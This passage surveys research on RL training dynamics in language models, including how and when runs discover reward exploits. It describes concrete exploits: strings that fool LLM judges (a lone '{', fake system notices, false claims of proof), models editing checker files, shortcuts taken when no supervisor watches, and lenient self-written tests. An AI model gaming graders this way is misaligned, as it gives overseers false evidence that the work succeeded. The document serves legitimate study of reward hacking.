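Neutral drift, in which a trait that makes no difference to success becomes more or less common by chance alone, is more closely related to the urn. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses it for words in a body of text that language models keep rewriting. A word's expected frequency never changes, but random fluctuations eventually eliminate all variants except one. A word's chance of being the one that remains equals its current share.

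| Process | Leader's expected share | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya urn | Stays the same | A random mixture |
| Neutral drift | Stays the same | One variant takes over, with a probability equal to its starting share |
| Sampled policy gradient, equal rewards | Increases | One behaviour takes over, and the early leader does so more often than its starting share |

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that the outcome in the last row occurs when there are several equally good actions and one bad one. With a small enough learning rate, both GRPO and the simpler algorithm REINFORCE end up choosing a single good action with probability 1. This result applies to unlimited training, and the table of success rates above shows how much of the minority behaviour can remain when a model already succeeds 99% of the time.

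### How long a worse behaviour can keep its lead

When competing behaviours earn different rewards, the more probable one can gain faster even if it earns less. In Geodesic's example of honest work worth 0.8 and an exploit worth 1, suppose the starting probabilities are 10% for honest work, 1% for the exploit and 89% for failure. The average reward is 0.09. The score for honest work then rises at a rate of 0.10 × 0.71 = 0.071, and the score for the exploit at 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.0091, so honest work gains almost eight times as fast.

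This lead is temporary in the exact-gradient model. Every behaviour with less than the highest reward eventually disappears, by the first part of Proposition 2.1. Once honest work has nearly all the probability, the average reward is about 0.8, so the advantage of honest work is close to zero while the exploit's is 0.2. The log of the ratio between exploit and honest work then rises at about 0.4 times the exploit's probability. If the exploit starts from a small probability p, it takes about 2.5/p units of training time to take over. That is 250 units for a probability of 1% and 2.5 million for one in a million.

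Even if a model would eventually find an exploit, doing so can take much longer than any real run lasts. Chance in sampling can shorten that time, as in Geodesic's small-batch runs that happened to find the exploit early.

Sampling can also lengthen the wait. Lochab and colleagues point out that a behaviour much rarer than one in G is usually missing from a group of G rollouts. They call its loss irreversible, which is true in practice but not strictly, because a softmax probability never reaches zero and a lucky sample can still bring the behaviour back. In a run as long as Zhong's, with 38,400 rollouts, a behaviour with a constant probability of one in a million would have about a 4% chance of appearing even once.

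Some algorithms can get stuck on a worse behaviour even with unlimited training. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) demonstrates this in a problem with three actions, using the natural gradient estimated from samples. Whether it happens depends on the baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward. If the baseline is low, even a mediocre action earns more than the baseline, so the action becomes more likely each time the policy samples it. Some of the plotted runs settled permanently on the second-best action. If the baseline is high enough, sampling a mediocre action makes it less likely, and the policy goes on to try the others. Although the exact natural gradient preserves the balance between equal behaviours, the natural gradient is prone to committing too early when it is estimated from samples.

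*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) introduces a measure of this self-reinforcement, the *committal rate*. If the policy happens to sample the same action at every step, and the combined probability of all other actions shrinks like 1/t^α after t steps, the committal rate is α. The paper proves that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate for worse actions is small.

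If the other actions have a combined probability of 1/t² at step t, counting from step 2, the chance that none of them ever appears again is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals one half. If their combined probability is 1/t, the product is zero, so one of them is certain to appear eventually. The softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of 1, which corresponds to the 1/t case and is just slow enough, in this calculation, to guarantee that another action appears.

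A good baseline removes much of the danger that a policy will commit too early to an action that succeeded by chance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) describes how subtracting the policy's own average reward lets even the sampled natural gradient reach the best action. It argues that this may happen more because the policy commits less aggressively than because the gradient estimates are less noisy. GRPO's group mean is an estimate of the same average. If all eight rollouts in a group show the same behaviour and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't commit further to that behaviour.

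But an update of zero doesn't move the policy away from that behaviour either. In the equations *Rate or Fate?* gives for error-free rewards, the speed of learning on a prompt with failure rate p is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5. A prompt that the model solves 99% of the time changes the policy about 127 times more slowly than one it solves half the time. Such a prompt therefore does little to reinforce the dominant solution or to help a rare alternative catch up.

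Some trainers discard groups with identical rewards. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes two multilingual runs that did this. Each task type's share of training then depended on how often its groups contained both successes and failures, so the mixture could change during the run even though the trainer had fixed it at the start. The logs didn't record which groups the trainer had discarded, so the research team could not reconstruct what the model had trained on.

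### What KL penalties and entropy bonuses change

Many trainers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With penalty strength β and starting probabilities π_0, the policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty is

π*_i ∝ π_0,i × exp(r_i/β)

The exponential factor is the same for equally rewarded behaviours, so the best policy keeps them in their starting proportions. Dang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE with this penalty preserves these proportions whenever it converges. A minority solution survives but never gets a larger share of the successes than it started with. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar result, in which each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability.

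When rewards are unequal, the KL penalty can make a temporary lead permanent. With β = 0.04, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies a behavior's starting odds by e^5, or about 148. If an exploit with a reward of 1 starts out ten times rarer than honest work with a reward of 0.8, the best policy produces the exploit about 15 times as often as honest work. If the exploit starts out 10,000 times rarer, honest work stays ahead by about 67 to 1, however long training lasts. A strong KL penalty therefore makes the final model depend less on early luck and more on the starting model.

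The penalty works less well in practice than in these equations. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with the usual penalty, or with none, correctly answered only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. One likely reason is that the usual penalty, reverse KL, is averaged over the current model's responses, so solutions that no longer appear contribute nothing to the estimate. The paper recommends forward KL, which is averaged over the starting model's responses, so the model keeps training on its old solutions.

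An entropy bonus instead rewards the policy for spreading out its probability. With a bonus of strength τ, the best policy gives each behaviour a probability proportional to exp(r_i/τ), regardless of its starting probability. Equally rewarded behaviours end up equally likely, which would undo an accidental lead. Lochab and colleagues derive the same even split among correct answers, but they warn that a bonus on the whole output can also raise the probability of wrong answers, which vastly outnumber correct ones. Trainers also usually apply the bonus to single tokens, so a model can earn it by varying its wording while using the same solution every time.

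### Evidence from language models

The most common sign of self-reinforcement in language models is a loss of variety. Researchers measure it with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Reinforcement learning usually raises Pass@1 but often lowers Pass@k for large k. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Pass@256 on two sets of mathematics problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) lists several papers that attribute this pattern to the feedback loop, in which the model most often samples and reinforces the successes that are already most likely.

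Falling Pass@k is consistent with the loop but is weak evidence for it. Supervised fine-tuning has no such loop, yet Dang and colleagues found that it also pushed a small model, Gemma-2-2B, towards a single line of reasoning per problem. A loss of variety within one run also doesn't show whether a second run would have kept a different solution.

Training with random rewards shows the effect of chance more directly. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B 32 times with rewards unrelated to correctness. The prompts contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. The checkpoint initially solved 20.5% of real test problems, and the best run reached 68.5% after 500 steps. In another 32 runs without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random rewards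 contain no information about mathematics, so the gains must come from abilities the model already had, which some runs happened to strengthen.

A second experiment in the same paper separates this luck from the feedback loop. Mao and colleagues trained a slightly earlier checkpoint 16 times on responses that another checkpoint had generated in advance, so the model's own progress could not affect its training data. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 points on average, but one run reached 80%, so the other fifteen must have gained less than half a point on average. Lucky rewards can evidently drive runs far apart even without the feedback loop.

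Barzdukas and colleagues tested their theory on language models by first training competing policies into them. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B, which used the same questions with a different label, fell from 40% to zero. These figures are averages over five runs, and three other models behaved the same way. The result confirms the first part of the proposition, that the policy with the highest reward wins, but chance could have little effect on the outcome in this setup.

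Another of their experiments comes closer to the contest between equals. They trained a model on a mixture of three policies that answer questions only up to a cutoff year, 80% with a cutoff of 2024, 15% with 2025 and 5% with 2026. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions from 2025, on which the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward. The 2025 policy rose to 81%, so it led the 2026 policy by at least 4.3 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data. The change is in the predicted direction, but its size is uncertain because the model's actual split before reinforcement learning may not have matched the data. When they then trained on 2026 questions, the 2026 policy rose to 96%, so its earlier disadvantage was not permanent.

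Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives. Its toy model includes an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that complete the training task equally often but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Three simulated runs with different starting mixtures of the two had identical success curves during training. Only the run in which aligned thinking was more common at the start behaved well in new situations.

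Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, looked for lock-in in settings where a better or safer strategy was available from the start. They converted a set of small grid worlds, originally designed for safety research, into text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. Some of these worlds have an *observed reward*, which the model trains on, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models lock into locally rewarding strategies before they discover safer ones. Some of the worlds fit that description better than others.

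In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, and the third stalled. Taking the shortcut when the supervisor is absent earns more observed reward than the safe detour, so longer or more varied training on the same reward probably would not favour the detour.

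In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to drive laps around a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. All the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow instead, which earned the 7B and 14B models an observed reward of about 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed laps without any training, scored only 24, although the paper puts the highest possible score at around 50. The two strategies seem to earn nearly the same reward, and if so, a model will probably settle on whichever one it samples first.

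Island Navigation is the clearest example of a worse behaviour that persists. The agent should reach a goal without stepping into the water, but the smaller models misidentified water as the goal and walked straight in. This ends the episode, and because each step loses a point, entering the water early scores better than wandering for a long time. GRPO compares rollouts only with one another, so it reinforced this behaviour. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, about 45 points, but the models had converged on entering the water.

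Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to break these patterns. An algorithm that assigns credit to single steps made no difference in the two worlds where they tested it. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut without preventing it, and a longer record of past moves didn't help. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 had no visible effect on the failures, and one of 0.1 made the output incoherent.

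Most of this lock-in had little to do with chance. Runs of the same setup usually got stuck on the same poor strategy, because the models could already read the grid well enough to head for the nearest reward and tried much the same strategy first each time. The exception was Island Navigation at 14 billion parameters, where one of three runs learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum.

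## Whether and when a run finds a reward exploit

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an exploit that the model produces during training. Suppose each rollout shows the exploit with probability p, its *propensity*. In a run of T steps with N rollouts each, the chance that the exploit appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT) ≈ 1 − e^(−NpT)

For 256 rollouts per step and 300 steps, or 76,800 rollouts in total, this gives:

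| Propensity | Expected number of exploits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 54% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7 | over 99.9% |

Luck decides whether a run samples the exploit when the model's propensity for it is between about 0.7 and 39 in a million. Across that range, the chance of sampling it rises from 5% to 95%. Nearly every repeated run will miss the exploit below the range, and nearly every run will sample it above. With ten times as many rollouts, both limits of the range are ten times lower, so an exploit that short runs find only occasionally can appear in every long run.

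Luck affects when a run finds the exploit over a wider range of propensities than it affects whether the run finds it at all. The exploit first appears after 1/(Np) steps on average, and the standard deviation of this waiting time is as large as the average. If the propensity p is 1 in 10,000, the average wait is 39 steps, but the exploit would appear within about four steps in one run in ten and would take 90 steps or more in another one in ten.

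The formula assumes that p stays constant. But p can change before the model has sampled the exploit, because updates that reinforce honest answers also shift the probabilities of other behaviours.

Producing an exploit once is also not enough for the model to learn it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, sampled a small model before training and found known exploits in 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, a run of 76,800 rollouts should contain about eight responses with exploits. In one such run the model produced five, but it never learned any of the exploits.

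### Exposure and the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The only grader was another language model, the *judge*, which compared each answer with a reference answer. Judges of this kind sometimes accept text that contains no answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The paper covers 14 families of these patterns.

Before training, the team submitted a string from each family to each judge on 471 problems. The share of problems on which the judge accepts the string is its *false-positive rate*. They also took 4,000 samples from the starting model on each set of problems to measure every pattern's propensity. *Exposure* combines the two measurements:

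exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of the run. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2.13% of responses and that the judge wrongly rewards 61% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3.

Even with a judge that accepted every exploit, the original model would have had an exposure below 0.03. The team therefore planted the patterns by taking 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replacing some with exploit strings, and fine-tuning the model on the resulting set. They made three versions of the starting model and varied the doses so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. The planted strings made up about a quarter of the examples in total, far more than one would expect in ordinary data.

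The 36 main runs each lasted 300 steps, with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. Twenty-four combined four judges, the three starting models, and a hard and an easy set of problems. Nine more used three other judges on the hard problems, and three control runs started from a model without planted patterns. Every 10 steps, the team tested the model on 200 answers. They counted a pattern as exploited once its successful use had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row, and took the earlier test as the *onset*.

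The model exploited a pattern in 12 runs, all on hard problems. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Exposure also predicted fairly well whether a run would find any exploit. Among the 21 hard-problem runs with planted patterns, 13 had a pattern with an exposure of at least 1.92, and 12 of those 13 ended in exploitation. None of the other eight did. The 1.92 cut-off is the lowest exposure at which an exploit took off in the first 24 runs, so it fits those runs partly by construction. But it also correctly classified eight of the nine runs with the other judges.

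A judge's accuracy on normal answers is a poor guide to whether a run will exploit it. One judge graded normal answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the older model it was developed from. Yet it accepted the answer "{" on 63% of problems, while the older model did so on 13%. On hard problems, all three runs with the more accurate judge ended in exploitation, compared with one of three with the older model.

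Because the team assigned the doses at random, they could also test whether propensity causes exploitation. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, each dose covered 112 combinations of run and pattern. Exploits took off in none of the combinations at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest. The trend falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because the nine cases came from only four patterns.

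In another test, four runs were repeated with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them, while false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that had become dominant in the original run, another began to spread rapidly only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

### Why luck mostly averages out

In the main runs, each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before its onset. If a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, the one that collects them fastest should reach onset first, and onset time should be inversely proportional to exposure. The results fit this closely. Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve puts the onset at about step 281/exposure^1.03, or step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4.

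Chance matters much less when onset requires hundreds of rewards. If rewards arrive at random at a constant average rate, the time to collect k of them has a relative standard deviation of 1/√k, which is 100% for one reward and 5% for 400. If one pattern has 1.3 times the exposure of another, the less exposed pattern would get the first reward 43% of the time but would reach 400 rewards first in only about one run in 10,000. Because onset requires so many rewards, removing one early reward at an exposure of 2 would delay it by only about half a step.

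Each reward also makes the pattern more common, so luck early in a run matters more than luck later. This should add little to the spread in these runs. If each reward raises the rate by the same amount and the rate ends at four times its starting value, the relative spread in the time taken to collect 400 rewards grows from 5% to only 5.4%.

Chance can still decide which pattern wins when their exposures are close. In the one blocked-pattern run whose outcome did not match the prediction from exposure, the winning pattern had an exposure of 2.04, while a losing pattern had 2.15. With rates that close, the weaker pattern would reach 400 rewards first about 23% of the time.

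In the main runs, seeds 0, 1 and 2 each use a different rotation of the planted doses, so a pattern might make up 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples under one seed and 0.3% under another. When runs against the same judge have different winners, most of that difference is by design. The study therefore offers indirect evidence about chance. The pattern with the highest exposure won all 12 races, and it should sometimes have lost if chance mattered much.

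### Onset in repeated runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran each of eight setups ten times to measure the spread between runs directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose instructions mention a test function without showing it. The model can get full reward by writing its own lenient version of the function. Here onset means the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit this loophole.

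To see how well a few runs predict others, they repeatedly split each setup's ten runs into two sets of five. The median onset in one set differed from the median in the other by 23.5% on average. If onset times follow a normal distribution, a difference of that size implies a standard deviation of very roughly 40% between single runs. All runs of a setup used the same prompt order, so this spread came from other sources, such as token sampling.

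That is far more than the 5% from the calculation above, which accounts only for rewards arriving at random at a given rate. A likely reason is that prompts differ in how far an exploit learned on one of them spreads to the rest. Deng and colleagues estimated these effects and identified prompts with an unusually strong influence on others. A run that happens to reward an exploit on such a prompt early could learn it well before other runs do. The runs also trained adapters at a fairly high learning rate, so fewer rewards may have been enough for the exploit to become common.

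The distribution of onset times can be predictable even when the onset in a single run is not. SimHack, the paper's simulator, tracks the probability that each prompt leads to a correct answer, an exploit or something else. At each simulated step, it samples rollouts and updates these probabilities using effects learned from real runs. After fitting SimHack to ten runs of a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset in the eight setups with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error from using five real runs of the same setup.

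More rollouts per prompt tended to make the onset earlier, as the exposure formula predicts. But a model that exploited the loophole more often at the start didn't always reach the threshold sooner. Prime Intellect, a company that tested hidden rewards for certain keywords, found that a behaviour's starting frequency can predict whether hacking emerges. These findings are compatible because the reward and the competing honest answers also affect the outcome.

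Few other studies report how many identical runs found an exploit. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), all five seeds of one setup found one, and the average share of exploits in test responses rose from 56% to 98%. Exploits were already the majority at the start, so these runs did not have to discover them. Five out of five is also compatible with a true share of only 55% of runs finding an exploit. Two of Çağatan and Zhao's three 7B runs found the Absent Supervisor shortcut described earlier. Runs that find an exploit can also differ in how much the resulting models misbehave elsewhere, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

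The timing of exploitation is partly predictable before exploitation becomes common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a score based on directly probing the model rose about 40 steps before the rate of hacking did. The score predicted later hacking even among checkpoints that still rarely hacked.

### Why hard prompts matter

The starting model in Lyu and colleagues' experiments solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts and each easy problem in five to seven. The two runs in each of twelve pairs used the same judge and starting model and differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the model exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation on easy problems.

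GRPO's group comparison offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The factor of 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

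A pattern also loses ground whenever the judge rejects it. On average it gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. A string with a false-positive rate of 63% easily meets that condition on hard problems but barely, if at all, on easy ones. Exposure leaves this out, so Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that includes it:

propensity × (false-positive rate − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

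Here q₀ is the judge's acceptance rate for the starting model's responses. This score also ranks the winner first in all 12 main runs, and it does better than exposure at separating patterns that take off from those that don't. It also helps explain the failed prediction in the blocked-pattern test. The judge accepted 30% of responses with the highest-exposure pattern and 26% of responses overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

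The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But Deng and colleagues' results also suggest that difficulty matters. Exploitation began earlier when they presented easy problems first than under many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete less with exploits. Four orders that they designed and selected with the simulator delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. Since reordering the same prompts can have such a large effect, two runs that shuffle their prompts differently may also find an exploit at different times.

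### When a better-paid exploit takes over

The first exploit a run finds doesn't always last. Lyu and colleagues trained six more models with only two planted patterns each, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. Before each run, they recorded a predicted winner and a range of steps for its onset. They predicted the winner correctly in all six runs, but the onsets came at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step because the winners spread faster than in the main runs.

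In pair A, the early winner was a claim that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, which competed with a claim that certain theorems prove it. In pair B, "{" competed with "Thought process:". In pair C, the claim about theorems competed with a fake system notice.

| Run | Acceptance of winner | Acceptance of rival | Rival's starting propensity | Winner's onset | Rival's onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
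| Pair A, run 1 | 61% | 90% | 0.59% | Step 60 | None |
| Pair A, run 2 | 61% | 90% | 0.39% | Step 50 | Step 70 |
| Pair B, run 1 | 69% | 86% | 0.66% | Step 40 | Step 50 |
| Pair B, run 2 | 69% | 86% | 0.56% | Step 40 | Step 170 |
| Pair C, run 1 | 90% | 30% | 1.87% | Step 60 | None |
| Pair C, run 2 | 90% | 30% | 2.02% | Step 50 | None |

In pairs A and B, the judge accepted the rival more often than the winner, and in three of these four runs the rival had replaced the winner by step 300. Early on, the average acceptance rate is a little over 20%, so both patterns exceed it and the more exposed one accumulates reward faster. Once the winner makes up most of each group, the average approaches the winner's acceptance rate. Another pattern can then gain only if the judge accepts it even more often and the model still samples it.

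In the first run of pair A, the rival had already vanished from the outputs, and the less successful exploit persisted until the end. This is lock-in as defined earlier, at least for the length of the run. According to the paper's appendix, each of the six runs started from its own checkpoint, fine-tuned on a different selection and order of examples, so the contrast with the second run may not be due to chance alone. The measured propensities don't explain the contrast, since the rival was initially more common in the run where it vanished. Chance during reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, but establishing that would take several runs from one of these checkpoints.

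In the softmax model from the previous section, a common behaviour can grow faster than one with a higher reward, and the same can happen here. Suppose the common behaviour makes up 80% of responses and is accepted 61% of the time, the rare behaviour makes up 1% and is accepted 90% of the time, and ordinary answers make up 19% and are accepted 22% of the time. The common behaviour's score then rises about 16 times as fast as the rare one's, and the rare one's probability falls. At 1%, the rare behaviour appears two or three times in a step of 256 rollouts. If its share drops far below 1 in 256, most steps contain no example of it to reward.

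### Onset with other rewards and loopholes

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges that score open-ended answers against a list of criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B on health questions and on instruction-following tasks. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 to the normal score whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature. Onset here requires both that the bonus has pushed the reward well above the normal score and that the feature has become common among top-scoring answers. With one run per combination, the onsets were:

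| Rewarded feature | Health questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Polite or blessing phrases | Step 68 | None |
| Particular words | Step 91 | Step 116 |
| A fixed format | None | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Step 460 | Step 478 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the two runs without hacking never found the feature because it was too rare in that kind of answer. Among the other six, hacking tended to start earlier when the feature was correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, so the normal reward discouraged it.

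Exploits began earlier with larger bonuses, though the size of the shift varied by exploit. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for particular words in health answers, and from step 316 to step 262 for the fixed format. The format results depend heavily on how onset is defined. At a bonus of 0.5, the onset ranges from step 301 to step 443 across reasonable thresholds.

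If single runs vary by roughly the 40% estimated from Deng and colleagues' data, the difference between steps 91 and 116 could easily be chance. The gap between 68 and 478 is probably too large to be chance, and the similar timing of self-praise on both kinds of task also suggests a systematic cause.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the solution in another. A model could solve the puzzle or edit the files so that the check passed anyway. Two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to cheat. Most of the models that had stayed honest then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, typically within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96%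 of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

Khalifa and colleagues also fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that contained cheating. In all three models they tested, cheating began later with a share of 5% than with 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B ended at about 80% cheating with all three shares, so the share affected only the timing. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and around 50% with the two higher shares. When the team removed every cheating example before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

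The starting model also affected which exploit became most common. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the checking program. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without those examples, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues report a single run per condition, so the counts show differences between models and data rather than how often repeated runs of the same setup lead to cheating.

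Models can also fail to find exploits that are within their abilities. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits were honest attempts at a solution that were wrong but passed weak tests.

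EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The waiting-time formula requires the unprompted rate, and a test that asks the model to cheat can greatly overestimate it.

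### Measuring a low propensity

In a follow-up, EleutherAI tried to measure such rates while they were still very low. The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on some kinds of exploit and tested intermediate checkpoints on others. At the first checkpoint, about 2.9 in 10,000 responses used an exploit. The team also tried a method meant to detect much rarer exploits, which starts the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to an exploit, then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The resulting estimate was only 3 in a billion.

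A forecast for 76,800 rollouts would give about 22 exploits using the measured rate, but practically none using the estimate. The method failed because most early exploits seemed accidental. At the third checkpoint, 62.5% of the 56 exploits came from reasoning that contained no words about exploiting or cheating, so the method was searching the wrong kind of reasoning.

Ordinary sampling avoids this bias but needs many responses. To be 95% confident that the run has less than a 5% chance of ever sampling an exploit, an auditor would have to sample about 4.5 million responses and find no exploits. That is 58 times as many responses as the run contains.

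Exploits that are close to taking off are much easier to find. With 256 rollouts per step, an exposure of 1.92 requires a propensity of at least 0.75%, so the pattern would appear about 30 times in Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples. A pattern absent from all of them probably has an exposure below 0.2, too low to matter within 300 steps in these experiments. It could still take off in a much longer run. Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve, extended far beyond the data, gives an onset at around step 10,000 for an exposure of 0.03.

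## Traits that differ between runs of the same setup

Repeated runs of the same setup differ most clearly in traits that don't affect the reward, and in experiments where the reward gives no fixed direction. Training can keep pushing runs towards an exploit that they miss at first, because the exploit earns reward, but there is no such pressure on traits that don't affect the reward.

### Sixty models that rated themselves

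In Zhong's experiment, the model set its own reward. Each run went through 2,400 prompts once. Most were about the model itself, and they included questions on AI risk and the model's persona, welfare and introspection, as well as moral dilemmas. After each answer, the program prompted the model for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving criteria, and used the number as that answer's reward. This prompt had two wordings. One was a plain request for a rating, and the other told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

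After training, all sixty models differed at least somewhat from one another. Before training, the model always introduced itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterward, the identities ranged from Llama-3, another company's model, to the Guardian Angel of China. One model produced a stream of hyphenated nonsense, and another exploited the rating question by presenting its answers as worth "a full Band 10/10".

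The untrained model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. After training, many checkpoints claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to suffer. But many models had also begun to answer yes to any question, so a yes to "are you suffering?" may reflect only that tendency. Zhong therefore also plotted the claims with the models that said yes excessively left out. Regardless of these claims, he thinks a model of this size is probably not a moral patient (a being whose welfare matters morally).

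A checkpoint's answers to different questions largely fitted together, so the personas are more than noise from sampling single answers.

Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project. He did not test most of the design choices separately, so it is unclear how much of the diversity comes from the self-given reward and how much from other choices, such as the small batches. Each step used a twelfth as many rollouts as in Khatri and colleagues' setup, which would make the random push on a general habit about 3.5 times as large per step at the same learning rate. The main result also only describes transcripts and does not measure how far apart two personas are.

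A fixed reward can also leave a model's persona undetermined. In *What am I if not an AI*, an external judge scored Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 identity prompts. Most of the reward depended on whether the model referred to itself as an AI, and the rest on engagement and coherence. The reward did not specify what the model should be instead. Mistral took on the same persona in every run, while Llama took on a different one each time. If these were separate training runs, chance determined Llama's persona but had little effect on Mistral's.

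### Why a self-given reward is an extreme case

An ordinary mathematics grader gives the same answer to the same prompt the same reward at step 10 and at step 500, in every run. In Zhong's setup, the grader is the model being trained, so each update can change the scores as well as the answers. Two runs that develop different styles can then also come to reward different answers, and nothing outside the model corrects the difference.

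In Zhong's design, the reward for the rating reply depended only on whether it named a valid number, so the model was not directly rewarded for rating itself higher. But the same weights produce both the answers and the ratings, so training the answers can also shift the ratings.

The softmax model from the section on self-reinforcement shows what this adds. Suppose two styles, with probabilities π_1 and π_2, make up all of the model's answers and receive average ratings r_1 and r_2. Then

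d/dt log(π_1/π_2) = 2 π_1 π_2 (r_1 − r_2)

If the ratings are equal and fixed, the right-hand side is zero, and only luck in sampling can move the balance. If the model instead rates a style more highly as it becomes more common, so that r_1 − r_2 = c(π_1 − π_2) with c > 0, any accidental lead grows by itself. At a 60/40 split, the log ratio rises at a rate of 0.096c, even though neither style was better to begin with. If c is negative, because the model rates rarer styles more highly, the two styles move back towards an even split. The narrow, consistent personas fit a positive c, though sampling luck alone could also produce them.

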